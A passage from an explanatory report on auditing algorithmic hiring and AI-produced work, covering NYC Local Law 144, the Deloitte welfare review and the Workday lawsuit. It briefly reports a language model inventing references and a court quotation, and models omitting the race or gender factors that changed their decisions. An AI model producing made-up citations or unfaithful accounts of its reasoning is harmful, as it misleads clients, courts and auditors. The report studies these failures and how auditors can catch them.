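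Arslan used only GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, and acknowledges that the samples were modest. With so few pairs, the auditors' judgement could have fallen by up to 15 percentage points under load without the study detecting it. Randomness in the model's answers may also have produced some of the "biased" pairs.

Another weakness of sorting by stated reasons is that a model may not mention race or gender even when one of them changed its decision, as Karvonen and Marks showed in hiring tests. An auditor should therefore reserve part of the queue for cases picked at random and report how many decisions nobody reviewed.

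### The Deloitte report

Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which software automatically penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

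In October the department published a corrected version without the false references and the quotation. This version disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. It did not publicly confirm that the model had caused the errors, though language models are well known to invent references.

The review had found defects in the software and poor traceability between its rules and the law. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed, but this was the client's statement, not a fresh check. Rudge pointed out that the corrected version often replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested that the original claims had not rested on any particular source. Someone with access to the software could still test the findings about defects, but the claims that relied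 on the false references are harder to defend.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Reproducible tests have the best support. In the stroke study, a program that anyone can rerun rejected most of the agent's reports without any human effort. A strict threshold will also reject small but real faults, so the auditor should keep the rejected reports.

**Planted faults** are the most direct way to test an auditor. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) scores an agent that audits AI-written research on whether it identifies claims the developers deliberately corrupted. If an agent finds all 24 of 24 planted faults, its true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably above 86%. The result is little evidence of how well it detects smaller faults or other kinds. Planted faults can also show whether two judges miss the same faults.

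Using **fixed records** is a sound principle, but there is less direct evidence for it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks an agent's own account of a trade as the weakest evidence and records from a broker or exchange as the strongest. In its invented example, an agent reports 3,000 shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800. The paper is a survey and does not measure how many more errors such records reveal. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) points out that a genuine record can also be incomplete. The auditor should therefore note what each file covers and omits.

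**Auditors built on unrelated models** have less evidence behind them than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend them, and calculate from assumed values that a conventional internal audit using a model from the auditee's own family would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. But Kohli found that using models from different developers made only a small difference to how independent they were. People seem to be more independent of each other, since Kohli estimates that ten people would supply four to six independent votes.

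**Human sign-off** is popular, but these studies do not measure its effect. Practitioners asked for human oversight of such tools in *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), which is based on ten interviews and a survey of 15 people. Deloitte's report reached the public despite having a large firm and a government department behind it. A signature is more informative if the signer states what they checked, for example, that they opened every reference and recalculated the main figures from the original records.

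## Deciding what a passed audit allows anyone to claim

Suppose a vendor pools its hiring records, finds no impact ratio below 0.8, and announces that its software is "free of bias". The announcement can be false even if the test result is correct. Critics call this *audit-washing*, which means using a narrow or weak audit to make a system look safer than anyone has shown it to be.

Suppose an auditor has records of 12,000 applications for 30 jobs at six employers. A vendor's hiring program selected 2,500 of 5,000 White applicants (50%) and 440 of 1,000 Black applicants (44%). The ratio of these rates is 0.88, the lowest for any racial group. The vendor then advertises, "Our hiring software has been independently audited and is free of bias."

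| Words in the advert | What the auditor tested |
|---|---|
| "Our hiring software" | Version 4.2, with the cut-off scores of six employers |
| "is" | Decisions from January to June 2026 |
| "free of" | Whether any pooled ratio fell below 0.8, which allows a 6-point gap |
| "bias" | Differences in selection rates by race |

A claim that the evidence supports would be much longer:

> From January to June 2026, version 4.2 selected Black applicants at 0.88 times the rate of White applicants (95% interval 0.82 to 0.95). No racial group had a lower ratio. These figures pool 30 jobs at six employers. Only 12 jobs had enough applicants to test separately, and in one of them the ratio for Black applicants was 0.70, a statistically significant gap. We left out 3,000 applicants who did not state their race. We did not test sex, age or disability, whether the scores predict job performance, or what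 recruiters did with the scores.

Employers probably most need to know the result for the single job, which the pooled figure hides, as it did for pymetrics. Marketing departments are unlikely to print the whole paragraph, so the auditor can write a two-sentence version that includes the failed job and require the client by contract to quote it unaltered. The claim should also lapse when the version changes or new results cast doubt on it, so that it doesn't become outdated like the register entry for Amsterdam's Smart Check.

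### Why a missing audit was not a violation

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on publication, so it tests what the public can learn from published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits of 391 employers in October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about a tool, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

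The other 95% had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. Suppose two employers buy the same program. The law applies to the first if it gives the program's score 40% of the weight, and the interview and work experience 30% each. It does not apply to the second if it gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each. Neither applicants nor researchers can see these weights.

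An employer with no published audit may therefore have no such tool, have one outside the law's scope, still be looking for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this *null compliance*. Outsiders can count the employers that show they comply, but not the ones that break the law. The 5% is a publication rate from a sample made up largely of employers that recruit Cornell graduates. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

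The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The first figure counts individual ratios and the second counts audits, so they don't necessarily conflict. If low ratios occurred at random at the rate of nine in 386, about 42% of audits with a full set of 23 ratios would contain at least one.

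Some evidence also suggests that employers held back bad results. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students started looking. The researchers don't know why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool. But employers have an incentive to withhold bad results, because a discrimination suit that uses the published figures as evidence could cost far more than the maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

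### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same set and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that these concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and the public posting of results. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, offers help with such audits.)

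The 17 potential violations among the 32 companies may involve fewer than 17 companies, because one company could account for several, and the review did not establish that any of them was an actual breach. The 32 companies also came from lists of companies that had published audits, so the review can't show how many others should have published one and didn't. The review is much stronger evidence about the city, whose staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

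The department mostly waited for complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. A few months earlier, in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head had told the City Council that it had not received a significant number of complaints. Given the failed test calls, the small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying. Mayuga also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this.

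*Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows such investigations and that the department rarely conducted them. The Comptroller's reading is later and comes from an official review, so it probably deserves more weight.

Timko and Schmidt report that the city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office, monitor the yearly audit requirement and have employers demonstrate their tools where appropriate. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These promises should improve how the city handles complaints, but they do much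 less to help it find an employer that wrongly publishes nothing.

Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a bigger budget, more staff, a new Research and Analytics Division and an early focus on algorithmic decision-making. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. This makes action under Local Law 144 more likely, but it doesn't show that the city has started to penalise employers.

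### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Local Law 144 has independence rules, but it still lets the client choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad results may lose next year's work. The favourable audit that pymetrics funded is only one case, and it doesn't show that the funding affected the result.

The best evidence on this comes from pollution control. *Null Compliance* cites an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), *Truth-telling by third-party auditors*. Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers changed the system:

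1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so nobody can tell how much random assignment would have achieved alone. Repeating a measurement at a chimney is also easier than repeating a hiring audit on confidential records. Still, this evidence is far better than the evidence for most rules on auditor independence.

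Having the regulator assign auditors would address pressure from clients most directly. The regulator would need funding, such as a levy on vendors, and enough expertise to check the auditors' work. New York's department said it lacked that expertise.

Accreditation would mainly address auditors' competence. It might have kept out the auditor who generated applicants' scores with a random number function, but accredited auditors would still have an incentive to keep their clients.

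A public register would make withdrawn audits visible. *Null Compliance* recommends that employers publish audits in a consistent format in one place, and that the law cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives it. The second change matters more, because a register of audits alone would not show how many tools should have been audited. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that more recent City Council bills, introduced in September, would instead require AI systems sold in the city to pass outside validation, whose value would depend largely on who picks the validator.

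### How an audit requirement can backfire

Some employers have avoided the duty by dropping a tool or by deciding that the law doesn't cover it. Of the 26 firms that answered a survey for *Null Compliance*, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Some employers may also have reduced the weight of a score just to escape the law, but that is conjecture. Whether dropping a tool is bad for applicants depends on how the recruiters who take over make their decisions, which the law doesn't require anyone to audit.

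A certificate could also discourage complaints, because applicants may assume that an audited tool is fair. There is little sign of this in New York, where applicants are unlikely to have been reassured by audits they never saw. The students often failed to find an audit report in half an hour, after clicking through 19 pages on average. A certificate seems more likely to satisfy officials. The city reviewed 32 companies' published audits and objected to one, although the Comptroller blamed poor procedures for this and didn't suggest that the audits had falsely reassured officials.

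Developers can tune a system to meet the threshold, as pymetrics did when it constrained its models during training. Suppose a program selects 50 of 100 people from group A and 38 of 100 from group B, a ratio of 0.76. Moving two borderline applicants from group B above the cut-off raises the ratio to 0.80. The program now passes, although the gap in selection rates has shrunk only from 12 percentage points to 10. New York's published audits contain few low ratios, which could reflect tuning but could equally reflect withheld reports or good results. Falsified readings just below a limit are well documented in the Gujarat experiment, but not in hiring.

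An organisation can also close a gap by treating the better-off group worse. In the earlier example of job X, cutting group A's selection rate from 50% to group B's 35% would raise the impact ratio from 0.70 to 1.0. Sixty fewer people from group A would get through, and no more people from group B would. The New York studies didn't measure this, so it remains a conjecture for hiring. It seems less likely in hiring than in lending, because an employer with ten vacancies still has to interview somebody, while a bank can approve fewer loans. An auditor can detect it by comparing both the ratio and the number of people selected from each group before and after a fix.

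### Audits that led to rulings

Outside audits can also have legal consequences. Global Witness, a campaign group, bought job adverts on Facebook in several countries without targeting either sex. According to Facebook's own figures, in France it showed the advert for mechanics mostly to men and the one for preschool teachers mostly to women.

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing Facebook job adverts to Dutch users. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. Meta disagreed with the French decision. The rulings are not legally binding and do not show that Facebook has since changed how it delivers job adverts.

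The tests did not explain why Facebook delivered the adverts so unevenly. Users' past clicks may largely explain it. But a finding of indirect discrimination doesn't require proof of intent, so Global Witness could make a narrow claim about who saw which advert and support it with Meta's own data. It also didn't need Meta's permission or access to the model. A test that found no skew would have supported an equally narrow claim, covering only those adverts in those countries at that time.

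### What an audit is worth in court

An impact ratio above 0.8 does not protect an American employer from a discrimination suit, and *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body had promised leniency to employers that publish audits. The lawsuit against Workday shows that many other factors can limit an audit's value as evidence.

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its tools. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the judge rejected claims that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact, the legal term for adverse impact. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications,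 while its customers decide whom to reject.

Workday has tested its software for bias, but the plaintiffs may never see the results. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The law firm Houston Harbaugh says the ruling also covers the testing code and results. According to a PYMNTS summary, Workday still had to hand over the historical data underlying its bias audits, so the privilege seems to protect the lawyers' selection of data but not the original records.

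A company can therefore have its lawyers run private tests and commission a separate audit for publication if it expects to pass. Nothing suggests that Workday did this, but anyone reading a favourable audit should ask whether the company ran other tests. Privilege also limits the company, because a party that relies on a privileged test to defend itself in an American court usually has to disclose it.

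The plaintiffs have also struggled to get data for their own audit. In the same order, the judge refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records, because the customers own them under their contracts, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). The plaintiffs might have to seek them from each employer. The judge did order Workday to produce its own EEO-1 reports and its records for the federal office that oversees government contractors. These concern Workday as an employer, so the plaintiffs can learn little from them about applicants to other companies. The judge also noted that imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value", so a court can still consider an audit with gaps in its data.

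In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also tried to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a small site's summary of the filings, gives the company's main arguments:

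- Two different companies built the three features in dispute, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- For most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that the features scored or ranked them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert had no data on age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

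The last argument is statistically weak. The plaintiffs say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications, so most applicants would be rejected or hear nothing with or without the features. To find an effect, someone would have to compare rejection rates by group between similar jobs, which requires the applicant records.

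The first argument is stronger, but it limits what Workday or any similar vendor can claim from an audit. If each customer's settings make the software behave so differently that a court has to judge discrimination job by job, a single pass for the whole product doesn't show that a particular employer's jobs are free of adverse impact. The second argument shows why employers should log which applicants a feature scored, since applicants can't find this out themselves.

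As of December 2026, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.
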